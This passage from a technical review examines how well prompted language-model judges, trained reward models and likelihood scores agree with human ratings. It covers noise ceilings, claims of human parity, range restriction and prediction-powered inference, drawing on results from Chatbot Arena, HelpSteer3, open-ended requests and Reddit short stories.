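People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, with a margin of about 11 points either way, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement between people is noise rather than a lasting difference in taste. Choices of "slightly better" were especially unstable, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where a participant had chosen "much better". This raises the highest agreement a model could be expected to reach, but it also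 makes the test easier.

### Testing claims of human parity

Many papers report that a prompted judge agrees with people at least as often as people agree with each other. The table compares these claims with the ceiling. The judge figure in the last row is an estimate, explained below.

| Study | Two people agree | Ceiling, at most | Judge agrees with one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | about 80% | 89% | over 80% |
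| *TaP* | nearly 80% | 89% | up to 90.3% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% | 94.1% | 86.7% |
| *AI scientists* | 92.6% | 96.2% | 95.7% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56.0% | 67.3% | about 57% |

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 was about as good as one more human rater, with up to nine points still to gain. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* did slightly worse than a human, but the gap is too small to matter with so few comparisons. The fourth row comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), in which three experts and a language model did the same labelling task. The model came close to the ceiling, so it predicted the experts' consensus better than a typical expert did, but it did not show better judgment than the consensus.

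The top figure from *TaP* is slightly above the ceiling, which should not happen if the assumptions hold. Chance could explain this, because the figure is the highest of several comparisons and 300 samples leave a margin of about three points. An unusually consistent annotator could also explain it.

A judge can appear to outperform human raters when it is compared with their majority vote while they are compared with each other. *STATe-of-Thoughts* reports that its judge matched the majority vote on 72% of pairs, and describes this as substantially above the 56% agreement between two people. But a majority vote is less noisy than one person's vote. The average majority contained 65.2% of the raters, so the judge should match a single rater on about 0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348, or 57%, of pairs. The true figure may be slightly higher because the judge did better where people agreed more,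 but most of the 16-point lead disappears.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this effect directly with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Replacing individual human coders with their majority vote raised the models' alpha by 0.08 on average, although the models' answers did not change.

Averaging ratings has the same effect. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, compared two judges with the mean of two experts' ratings and warned against concluding that the judges had outperformed the experts. On one of three qualities, the experts' chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.40, while both judges reached at least 0.63 against the experts' mean. If 0.40 is the reliability of one expert, a third expert would reach only about 0.48 against that mean,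 and a perfect evaluator would reach 0.76. The judges seem better than a single expert on this quality, though the 0.40 is very uncertain. On the quality where the experts agreed most, at 0.80, the judges reached no more than 0.72 and were worse than a single expert.

Correlations need to be interpreted with the same care. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that two prompted judges and three student annotators correlated with one another at between 0.735 and 0.804. They rightly describe their main judge as on par with a student, but a perfect evaluator would have reached a correlation of about 0.86 to 0.90.

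### Human parity in translation

Translation research allows a more thorough test because its yearly shared task has produced several sets of human ratings for the same translations. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) treated one set as the truth and ranked the other human evaluators alongside the automatic metrics. No rater contributed to more than one set, since any overlap would have inflated human agreement.

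Humans who used the same error-marking method as the reference raters consistently ranked highest only in the 2020 data. On English-to-German translations from 2023, the metric MetricX-23-QE-XXL had a tie-calibrated accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 58.4% and 57.7% for two such human evaluators. The metric and both humans were statistically tied at ranking whole systems.

Proietti and colleagues still think it is premature to claim parity. Tie-calibrated accuracy may favour metrics, which give continuous scores, over people, who give discrete ones. The 2023 English-to-German comparison covered only 145 source segments. The translations may also have been too easy to judge, because a metric that assessed only fluency ranked level with one of the human evaluators. A metric can also rise in the ranking by imitating the reference raters' habits, and one research team reached exceptionally high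 agreement by optimising a metric to match the raters.

Noise in human ratings is another reason for caution, because agreement between two noisy sets of ratings is not an upper bound for metrics. Proietti and colleagues introduced the human evaluators partly to establish such a bound, but a metric that predicted the consensus perfectly should outrank every individual human. A metric that only matches the human evaluators may still have much room to improve, and one that outranks them has beaten one person's rating of each translation. Collecting several ratings per translation, as Proietti and colleagues recommend, would show how much room remains.

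### When all the responses are similar

A correlation also falls when the responses are close in quality, even if the evaluator and the raters make the same errors as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. It follows from the definition of reliability:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Suppose the standard deviations of true quality, a rater's error and the evaluator's error are 1, 1.33 and 1. The rater's reliability is then 0.36, which puts a ceiling of 0.60 on an evaluator's correlation with the rater, and this evaluator's correlation is 0.42. If the standard deviation of true quality were half as large, the ceiling would fall to 0.35 and the evaluator's correlation to 0.16.

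Adding a very bad response has the opposite effect, as the deliberately bad candidates did in Landesberg's data.

Even professionals struggle to agree on which of two similar responses is better. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) chose pairs of translation systems that an automatic metric could not reliably separate. Three professional translators judged each pair of translations, and their agreement on which was better (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. The study did not include a comparison group of systems far apart in quality, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the systems' similarity.

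Some of the disagreement came from the rating method. When translators marked two translations separately and the same error appeared in both, they marked it consistently only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. Showing them the translations side by side raised those figures to 68% and 79%, and raised alpha to 0.25 and 0.36. Better rating methods can therefore raise the ceiling on correlation without adding raters.

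If an evaluator's job is to choose among good responses, its correlation on similar responses can still be the relevant one, even when it is low. *Towards better measurement of progress in machine translation* (Proietti, 2026) addresses this problem with harder benchmarks and a metric that compares two translations directly, which improved accuracy on high-quality output.

### What a correlation saves

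One practical way to value a correlation is to count the human ratings it can replace. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a small set of human ratings with a large set of automatic scores. To estimate a system's average human rating, a developer has people rate *n* responses and runs the evaluator on those and on *N* others. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\bar h_{\text{rated}}+\lambda\,(\bar m_{\text{unrated}}-\bar m_{\text{rated}})$$

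where *h̄* is an average human rating, *m̄* is an average evaluator score, and λ sets how much weight the evaluator gets. If the rated responses happened to be better than the rest, the evaluator's averages will tend to show it and pull the estimate down. An evaluator that scores everything 10 points too high does no harm, because the 10 points cancel in the subtraction.

With the best λ and many unrated responses, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction *r*², where *r* is the Pearson correlation between the evaluator's scores and the human ratings. The effective number of human ratings therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *r*²).

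| *r* | Human ratings saved | Growth in effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.10 times |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.33 times |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1.96 times |
| 0.9 | 81% | 5.3 times |

By this measure, many correlations that sound high are of little use. A developer who needs 1,000 human ratings would still need 750 with an evaluator whose correlation with human ratings is 0.5, but only 190 if the correlation is 0.9.

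The noise ceiling also limits how many ratings an evaluator can save. Since *r* against single ratings cannot exceed √ρ, the share saved cannot exceed the reliability, ρ. With a reliability of 0.36, even a perfect evaluator would save only 36% of the ratings, because the developer still has to average out the raters' errors.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, August 2026) ranks translation metrics by this quantity. It compares systems in pairs, so *r* is the correlation between the human and automatic score differences for the same source text. The paper averages *r*² over all pairs of systems. Across six datasets from 2022 to 2024, the best metric in each saved between 9% and 19% of the human ratings.

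The same metrics had system-level correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. On the English-to-Chinese data, CometKiwi had a system-level correlation of 0.99 and saved 19%, while the metric eBLEU had a correlation of 0.91 and saved 1%. System-level correlations average away errors on single translations, but those errors determine how many ratings a metric can replace. Range restriction probably contributes to the low savings too. Averaged over metrics and systems, correlations with human scores were 0.27 to 0.43 for individual translations and 0.17 to 0.25 for differences between two translations of the same text. Taking the difference removes the difficulty shared by the two translations but keeps the rating errors in both. Gao and colleagues did not separate out disagreement between raters, so we can't tell from the savings how far the metrics fall short of a perfect one.

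Gao and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals using only the automatic scores from GEMBA, a prompted judge, and the intervals contained the human result about 30% of the time. Adding human ratings through prediction-powered inference brought that share close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

### Judging a better model

Developers would most like to save on human labels when testing a new model that may be better than any available judge, but the savings are smallest there. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The paper's main result covers yes-or-no scores, such as whether an answer is correct.

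If a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a judge grades 80 of those answers correctly, the best case is that the judge catches all 20 of the model's errors and wrongly rejects 20 correct answers, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.375, and adding the verdicts to the human labels is worth having 1.6 times as many labels. As both accuracies approach 100%, this factor approaches 2 but never exceeds it. In experiments on the knowledge test MMLU and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

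They also showed that a high agreement rate guarantees little if nobody corrects the judge's bias. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so it can misorder models up to 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points, so guaranteeing their order from agreement alone would require more than 99% agreement.

The theorem matters less for preference votes between evenly matched systems. Each system wins about half the time, so the theorem doesn't cover any judge that is right more than half the time. Noise in the votes then limits how much a judge can help. If two people agree on 73% of pairs, as researchers did in Stiennon and colleagues' study, even a judge that perfectly predicted the majority would make each human vote worth at most 1.85 votes without a judge.

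## Which evaluators agree most with people?

The best prompted language-model judges agree with people slightly more often than the best trained reward models on general chat, but a small reward model trained on readers' votes beats much larger judges on short stories. On open-ended requests, the ranking depends on the statistic used, and plain likelihood scores sometimes beat both judges and reward models. A reward model has an advantage when its training labels come from the same source as the test labels, so a comparison is hard to interpret without knowing where the training labels came from.

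### Chatbot Arena votes in 2024

Frick and colleagues tested 13 trained reward models and seven prompted judges on their 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena. They tested most of the judges with each of two instructions, one from the benchmark Arena-Hard and one from AlpacaEval. The table shows selected results, using the instruction that gave each judge the higher accuracy.

| Evaluator | Kind | Pairwise accuracy | System-level Spearman |
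|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| Athene-RM-70B | Reward model | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 66.1% | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompted judge | 65.3% | 0.86 |
| Athene-RM-8B | Reward model | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| "Longer is better" | Fixed rule | 59.8% | 0.34 |
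| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Reward model | 59.3% | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 56.6% | 0.95 |

GPT-4o's lead over the best reward model is just over one point. Chance alone moves each accuracy by at least 0.7 points either way, and the wording of the instruction can move it much more. GPT-4o-mini agreed with users on 66.5% of pairs under the Arena-Hard instruction but 62.8% under the AlpacaEval one. The judges were still clearly ahead as a group, since only three of the 13 reward models beat the weakest judge. Combining several judges' verdicts raised the best accuracy to 68.6%.

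The judges' advantage was largest on mathematics prompts, where GPT-4o reached 72.6% and Athene-RM-70B 68.6%. On coding prompts it was about one point.

A reward model's size was a poor guide to its accuracy. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, with 340 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a rule that favors the longer response, and so did four other reward models. This result reflects the votes as much as the models, since users preferred the longer response about 60% of the time. On the pairs where the shorter response won, the ranking was completely different. Nemotron came first with 62.7%, while Athene-RM-70B scored 55.8%, GPT-4o 52.7% and the reward model Starling-RM-34B only 39.2%. These figures show that some of the agreement at the top of the main table comes from favoring longer responses, as users did. They don't show that Nemotron is the better evaluator, because an evaluator that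 favors length is bound to do badly on pairs selected this way.

It is unclear whether any of the 13 reward models were trained on Chatbot Arena votes. This matters most for the two Athene models, the most accurate of the 13, because four of the benchmark's nine authors also worked on Athene. If Athene was trained on such votes, its narrow loss to GPT-4o would be weaker evidence that reward models in general can nearly match GPT-4o.

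The ranking of evaluators also depends on the statistic. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy of all the evaluators, but its system-level Spearman correlation of 0.95 is the highest of any reward model. This is possible because random errors largely cancel over thousands of pairs. The length rule is right more often on single pairs, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.34 because its errors always favor long-winded systems and so do not cancel.

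Frick and colleagues also tested the evaluators on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, both from the same language model. A program supplied the labels, on the assumption that an expert would prefer the correct answer. Athene-RM-70B averaged 69% over five benchmarks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68%, but the gaps between evaluators were larger on some subjects. On mathematics, Claude led by 86% to 79%. On programming tasks, the 8-billion-parameter reward model Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B reached 74%, while no prompted judge did better than 58%. The same reward model had scored only 59% on users' votes. A ranking of evaluators by agreement with people is therefore weak evidence of how well they spot correct answers, and vice versa.

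### Newer judges on the same votes

Two years of progress in language models have added little to this kind of agreement. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the Chatbot Arena votes and on HelpSteer3, another set of human preference labels.

| Evaluator | Kind | Arena votes | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 69.8% | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prompted judge | 69.2% | 78.4% |
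| GPT-5 (chat) | Prompted judge | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| R-Align-14B | Generative reward model | 65.7% | 76.3% |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | Generative reward model | 65.6% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Prompted judge | 65.2% | 74.1% |
| RRM-32B | Generative reward model | 65.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | Prompted judge | 64.7% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Prompted judge | 62.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 62.2% | 72.9% |

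Gemini 2.5 Pro was only two points ahead of GPT-4o's result from 2024, and part of that gap may come from a different instruction. Gemini 3 Pro scored seven points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, behind Qwen3-14B, a small open model with no special training as a judge. But Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, so it was not a weak judge in general. Its verdicts seem to differ from those of Arena users in particular.

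Reasoning at length before the verdict didn't reliably help either. On the Arena votes, turning thinking on lowered GPT-5's score by 1.9 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.5, but raised DeepSeek-V3.2's by 0.4 and the small Qwen3-4B's by 1.1.

Every evaluator in the table scored higher on HelpSteer3 than on Arena, usually by about ten points. One reason is probably that HelpSteer3 has about three annotators for each item, while each Arena label is a single user's vote, so HelpSteer3's labels contain less noise. The Arena data can't show how close 69.8% is to the noise ceiling, because no two users voted on the same pair.

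Lai and colleagues trained generative reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so the same model can be compared before and after training. They rewarded one version for every correct verdict, and the other, R-Align, only when a second model also approved of its reasons. The training data included the HelpSteer3 training set and several other collections, but no Arena votes.

| Model and training | Change on HelpSteer3 (same source) | Change on Arena votes (other source) |
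|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict only | +1.4 points | +0.5 points |
| 14B, R-Align | +2.2 points | +0.5 points |
| 8B, verdict only | 0.0 points | +1.5 points |
| 8B, R-Align | +0.2 points | +1.4 points |

The gains were all small. The larger model gained more on the source it had trained on, while the smaller one gained more on the source it had not trained on. On HelpSteer3, the best trained model scored 3.6 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, which reached 79.9%, even though the trained model had learned from labels from the same source.

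### Open-ended requests

Arena users often ask questions that have a right answer, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests that have many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They took 50 such prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected two sets of human judgments. In one, people rated 15 responses to each prompt from 1 to 5. In the other, people compared ten pairs of responses to each prompt, indicating which response was better and by how much. Each response and each pair received 25 independent judgments, giving 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

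Rater noise can't explain much of the shortfall in agreement, because each response has 25 ratings. Even if a single rater's reliability were only 0.1, the average of 25 would have a reliability of 0.74, and a perfect evaluator could reach a correlation of 0.86 with that average.

The study covered 56 language models that scored responses by likelihood, six reward models from the top of a public leaderboard, and four judges. The judges were GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model fine-tuned to grade against a rubric, each used with two rubrics. The reward models had already been trained on other people's labels. For the pairs, Jiang and colleagues correlated the difference between an evaluator's two scores with the difference in human preference. They call the coefficient Pearson's in the text and Spearman's in the tables.

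| Evaluator | Kind | 750 rated responses | 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Reward model | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, overall quality | Prompted judge | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Likelihood | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Reward model | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Tulu-3-70B | Likelihood | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, helpful–honest–harmless | Prompted judge | 0.33 | 0.17 |
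| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Nemotron-70B-Reward | Reward model | 0.08 | 0.16 |

On the rated responses, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for likelihood, 0.33 for reward models and 0.31 for language-model judges. These averages are misleading because a single model, Nemotron-70B-Reward, lowers the reward models' average. Without it, they would average 0.38 and come first. The best reward model, with 8 billion parameters, was ahead of the best judge, but with 750 responses each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the two are effectively tied. The choice of rubric made a bigger difference, as GPT-4o's correlation was 0.10 higher when it graded overall quality than when it graded helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

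The evaluators ranked differently on the pairs. Likelihood scores from all 56 language models, the smallest with half a billion parameters, correlated with human preference better than GPT-4o did and better than every reward model except Tulu-3-8B-RM. Picking the best of the 56 slightly overstates how well likelihood does, but even the worst had a correlation of 0.31.

Part of GPT-4o's fall is expected, because the correlation pools rated responses across 50 prompts while each pair compares responses to the same prompt, and because a five-point scale produces many ties. Neither reason applies to scalar reward models, so they should have done relatively better on pairs, yet five of the six did worse. For open-ended requests, then, ranking high on a reward-model leaderboard did not guarantee beating the simplest baseline.

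### Similar responses and divided raters

Jiang and colleagues also report that all three kinds of evaluator agree less with people when responses are close in quality. They suggest that developers mostly train these models on responses that differ more clearly. Range restriction offers a simpler explanation. The correlation it predicts for a subset with similar human ratings is

$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

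where *r* is the correlation on the full set and *u* is the standard deviation of the human ratings in the subset divided by that in the full set. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, *u* is 0.66 for the middle 80% of responses, 0.46 for the middle 60% and 0.30 for the middle 40%.

The table compares these predictions with the average correlations in the study, for subsets of responses with the most similar ratings across all prompts.

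| Responses kept | Likelihood: observed (predicted) | Reward models: observed (predicted) | Judges: observed (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.18 (0.23) | 0.16 (0.21) |
| 60% | 0.24 (0.18) | 0.18 (0.16) | 0.14 (0.15) |
| 40% | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.12 (0.09) |

The observed values fall on both sides of the predictions, so range restriction alone could account for nearly all of the decline. The calculation is rough, because it assumes the ratings are normally distributed and applies the formula to averages over several evaluators. Still, there is no need to assume that evaluators are especially bad at judging similar responses.

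Another check by Jiang and colleagues also suggests that much of the agreement on the full set came from distinguishing between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. They picked the most similar 40% of responses within each prompt, which left the differences between prompts in place. The reward models' correlation fell only from 0.33 to 0.30, while the judges' fell from 0.31 to 0.23 and that of likelihood scores hardly changed.

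When raters were divided, only likelihood scores consistently agreed less with people, although the study's summary reports a substantial drop for all three kinds of evaluator. Jiang and colleagues ranked the 750 rated responses by how much the 25 raters disagreed, using six measures of disagreement. On the 120 most disputed responses, the reward models' average correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.36, depending on the measure, compared with 0.33 on the full set. The judges' average ranged from 0.25 to 0.34, compared with 0.31. The correlation for likelihood scores fell under every measure, from 0.36 to between 0.06 and 0.29.

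Results on smaller subsets are more dramatic but much less reliable. On the 30 most disputed responses, the reward models' correlations averaged −0.07 under one measure and 0.38 under another, but a correlation over 30 responses has a margin of error of more than 0.3 either way. Range restriction probably also affects these results, because disputed responses tend to cluster in the middle of the scale. A response can average close to 1 or 5 only if most raters agree on it.

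### Short stories

Trained models have their clearest lead in creative writing. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from a Reddit forum where people post short fiction in response to prompts and readers upvote the stories they like. Each test pair contains two stories written for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes is labeled as preferred. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories posted since 2023, and the training set has 43,827 pairs from earlier years.

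Because upvotes are a noisy signal, Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with close totals. They kept a pair only if the more popular story had appeared later, since an older story has had more time to collect votes. The longer story had more upvotes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed more pairs until length no longer predicted which story was more popular. An evaluator therefore can't do well on this test just by preferring long stories, as it could on the Arena votes.

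The best scalar reward model, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed with the upvotes on 78% of pairs. A generative reward model that gave only a verdict did almost as well, but one that also learned to write out its reasons reached 72%.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in the first version of *LitBench*, list the results for ten prompted judges:

| Prompted judge | Agreement with upvotes |
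|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |

The five-point gap between the reward model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is well beyond chance, since each figure has a margin of error of less than two points either way. Training on upvotes made a much larger difference. A prompted Llama 3.1 8B did only slightly better than random guessing, and a trained model of the same size scored about 20 points higher.

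Fein and colleagues gave the judges a fair chance by testing six instructions, three of which told the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. For each family of models, they kept the instruction that worked best on 500 pairs from the training set. But the judges were not given 43,827 examples of what this forum likes, and none of them is a current frontier model.

The reward model's lead depends on a close match between the training labels and the test labels, and for small models, drawing both from the same forum was not enough. Fein and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter reward models on less filtered Reddit pairs from that forum. With 395,000 pairs that did not control for time of posting, accuracy stalled at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that controlled for time but not length, it stalled at 70%, and the model strongly preferred longer stories. Both figures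 are below the 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge. However, the first version of the paper reports that even 1-billion-parameter models beat Claude after training on pairs that had gone through the same filters as the test pairs.

A separate experiment tested the 8-billion-parameter reward model with new stories and different readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked the best and worst story for each prompt. Forty-six crowd workers then compared the two stories, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the story the model had ranked best 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance.

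This supports the reward model only weakly. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, yet people preferred the model's choice in little more than half of their votes. With roughly 460 votes, the margin of error would be about five percentage points even if every vote were independent, and votes on the same pair are not. The experiment also replaced both human authors with language models and Reddit users with crowd workers. Either change could have reduced agreement, as could disagreement among the crowd workers.

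### Where each kind leads

The next table compares the best trained reward model with the best prompted judge on each test. The figures are pairwise accuracies, except those for the open-ended requests, which are correlations.

| Test | Reward model trained on labels from the same source? | Best reward model | Best single prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, 2024 | Unclear | 66.6% | 67.7% |
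| Arena votes, 2026 | No | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | Yes, among others | 76.3% | 79.9% |
| Open-ended requests, ratings | No | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Open-ended requests, pairs | No | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Reddit stories | Yes | 78% | 73% |
| New AI-written stories | No | 56% | About 50% |

On general chat, prompted judges agree with people more often than trained reward models do, and their lead on Arena votes was wider in 2026 than in 2024. The comparison is uneven, because the best trained model in the 2026 results has 14 billion parameters and the judges ahead of it are leading commercial models. When the starting model was the same, training raised agreement with Arena users in all four cases that Lai and colleagues measured. A developer who can afford to call the largest judge for every response may not need a reward model for chat, but one limited to a small evaluator would do better to train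 it.

Trained models lead where the raters have a particular taste and there are many examples of it, as with the Reddit stories. The open-ended requests are an exception, because Tulu-3-8B-RM led the judges there even though it had not been trained on any of those raters' labels. But the other five reward models did no better than GPT-4o on ratings, and only one was ahead of it on pairs, and only slightly, so the result is evidence for one reward model rather than for reward models in general.

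Likelihood scores did best on the open-ended pairs, and they require no extra training. A study that omits them may therefore overstate the value of a trained model that beats the judges, since likelihood scores may beat those judges too. *LitBench* and both sets of Arena results omit them.

In several cases, which evaluator agrees most with people depends on the statistic used. The reward model that came last on individual Arena pairs was the best reward model at ranking whole systems. GPT-4o nearly matched the best reward model on pooled ratings but fell far behind it on pairs. In translation, the rank of a prompted GPT-4 judge depended on how ties were treated, and whether CometKiwi or GPT-4o ranked higher also depended on the direction of translation.

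## Why can a small trained evaluator agree with people more than a much larger generator?

A small trained evaluator can agree with people more than a much larger generator mainly because its developers trained it on labels from the same people. The larger model is usually better at identifying a response's strengths and weaknesses, but agreement also depends on how much weight the raters give each quality, which a model doesn't learn just by being larger. Position bias and coarse scores in the larger model's judgments can add to the small model's lead, as can quirks shared by the small model's training and test data. The lead often shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when the raters or the prompts change.

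### Training on the raters' own labels

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) tested 21 language models as judges on 11,765 preference pairs from 17 public datasets. The largest, Kimi-K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters and picked the response labeled as better 72.7% of the time without any training on the labels. Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, scored 63.8% before training and 72.9% after fine-tuning on pairs from the same datasets. Chance moves each figure by about 0.8 points, so the fine-tuned model performed about as well as one 700 times its size. Only nine of the 17 datasets have human labels. The others use verdicts from AI models or benchmark answers, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people.

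Training helps larger models too. Qwen3.5-27B went from 70.8% to 75.7%, which put it ahead of the small model again. Llama-4-Scout, with 109 billion parameters, gained much less and reached 68.5%, still below the small model after the same training.

The small model needed a lot of labels. The full training set had 35,156 pairs, or about 2,000 per dataset. With 256 pairs per dataset, fine-tuning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by only 1.9 points, and none of the three larger models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned gained more than 0.2.

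### Same qualities, different weights

Suppose a response has two independent qualities, content *c* and style *s*, each with a variance of 1. Raters care about both, but slightly more about style:

$$h = 0.6c + 0.8s$$

Their ratings also have a variance of 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A large judge sees content perfectly and ignores style, so its score is *c*, and its correlation with the raters is 0.60. A small model has learned the raters' weights but perceives responses badly. Its score is *h* plus random noise with a variance of 0.5, and its correlation with the raters is

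$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.5}}=0.82$$

| Evaluator | Correlation with raters | Correlation with content |
|---|---|---|
| Large judge, content only | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Small model, raters' weights plus noise | 0.82 | 0.49 |

The large judge is better at assessing content, so it suits a developer who wants correct answers. The small model is better for predicting these raters, and still would be even if it were much noisier. Its correlation with their ratings falls to 0.60 only when the variance of its noise reaches 1.78, well above the variance of the ratings themselves.

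The example depends heavily on the large judge giving style no weight at all. If it gave style a third of the weight it gives content, it would match the small model's 0.82, and if it weighted the two equally, it would reach 0.99. The gap is also smaller if good content and good style tend to go together. At a correlation of 0.5, the judge that ignores style reaches 0.82 and the small model 0.86. Different weights can therefore explain a large gap only if the judge neglects something the raters care about and that its other criteria don't capture.

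### Do judges see different things or value different things?

Cao and colleagues wanted to separate what judges perceive from what they prioritize, so they asked each judge which response was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humor and factual accuracy. They asked every attribute question with the responses in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls, and mostly counted only answers that stayed the same when the order was reversed.

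Judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of comparisons of individual attributes, such as specificity and insight, compared with 91.9% for judges who chose the same winner. These figures exclude two small models that mostly picked whichever response came second. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two answers about a home workout was better. All 19 rated one answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the other more insightful.

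The 85.9% agreement overstates how similar the judges' perceptions are. When two judges chose different winners, both gave a consistent answer on only 22% of the attribute comparisons. When Cao and colleagues used a single presentation order, agreement fell to 69.5%. Agreement was also low on some of the most important attributes, at 66% for whether the final answer was correct and 64% for factual accuracy. A larger model may well have an advantage on those attributes.

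Cao and colleagues then estimated each judge's priorities with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{judge picks A})=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

Here *d*ₖ is +1 if the judge found more of attribute *k* in A, −1 if it found more in B and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. The weight *w*ₖ measures how strongly that attribute predicts the judge's choice. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated on different halves of the data, but the correlation between different judges' weights averaged only 0.61. For Gemma-3-27B, for instance, empathy had a larger weight than correctness.

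This suggests a way to adapt a judge without retraining it. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute answers, discarded its overall verdict and fitted new weights for the answers to each dataset's labels. Averaged over all judges and datasets, agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. On the nine human-labeled datasets, the average gain was 4.7 points, ranging from 0.1 on HelpSteer2 to 16.5 on MT-Bench. The gain was 2.0 points on a set of Chatbot Arena votes and 8.8 on Reddit votes. The small gains on general chat and the larger one on Reddit fit the earlier finding that trained models lead where raters have a particular taste.

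For four judges, they compared reweighting with fine-tuning by LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's own unchanged. Both used the full training set:

| Judge | Untrained | Reweighted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

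On the Qwen models, reweighting achieved 62% to 72% of the gain from fine-tuning without changing anything inside the model. On Llama-4-Scout, it did better than fine-tuning. With only 256 labels per dataset, it outperformed fine-tuning on all four.

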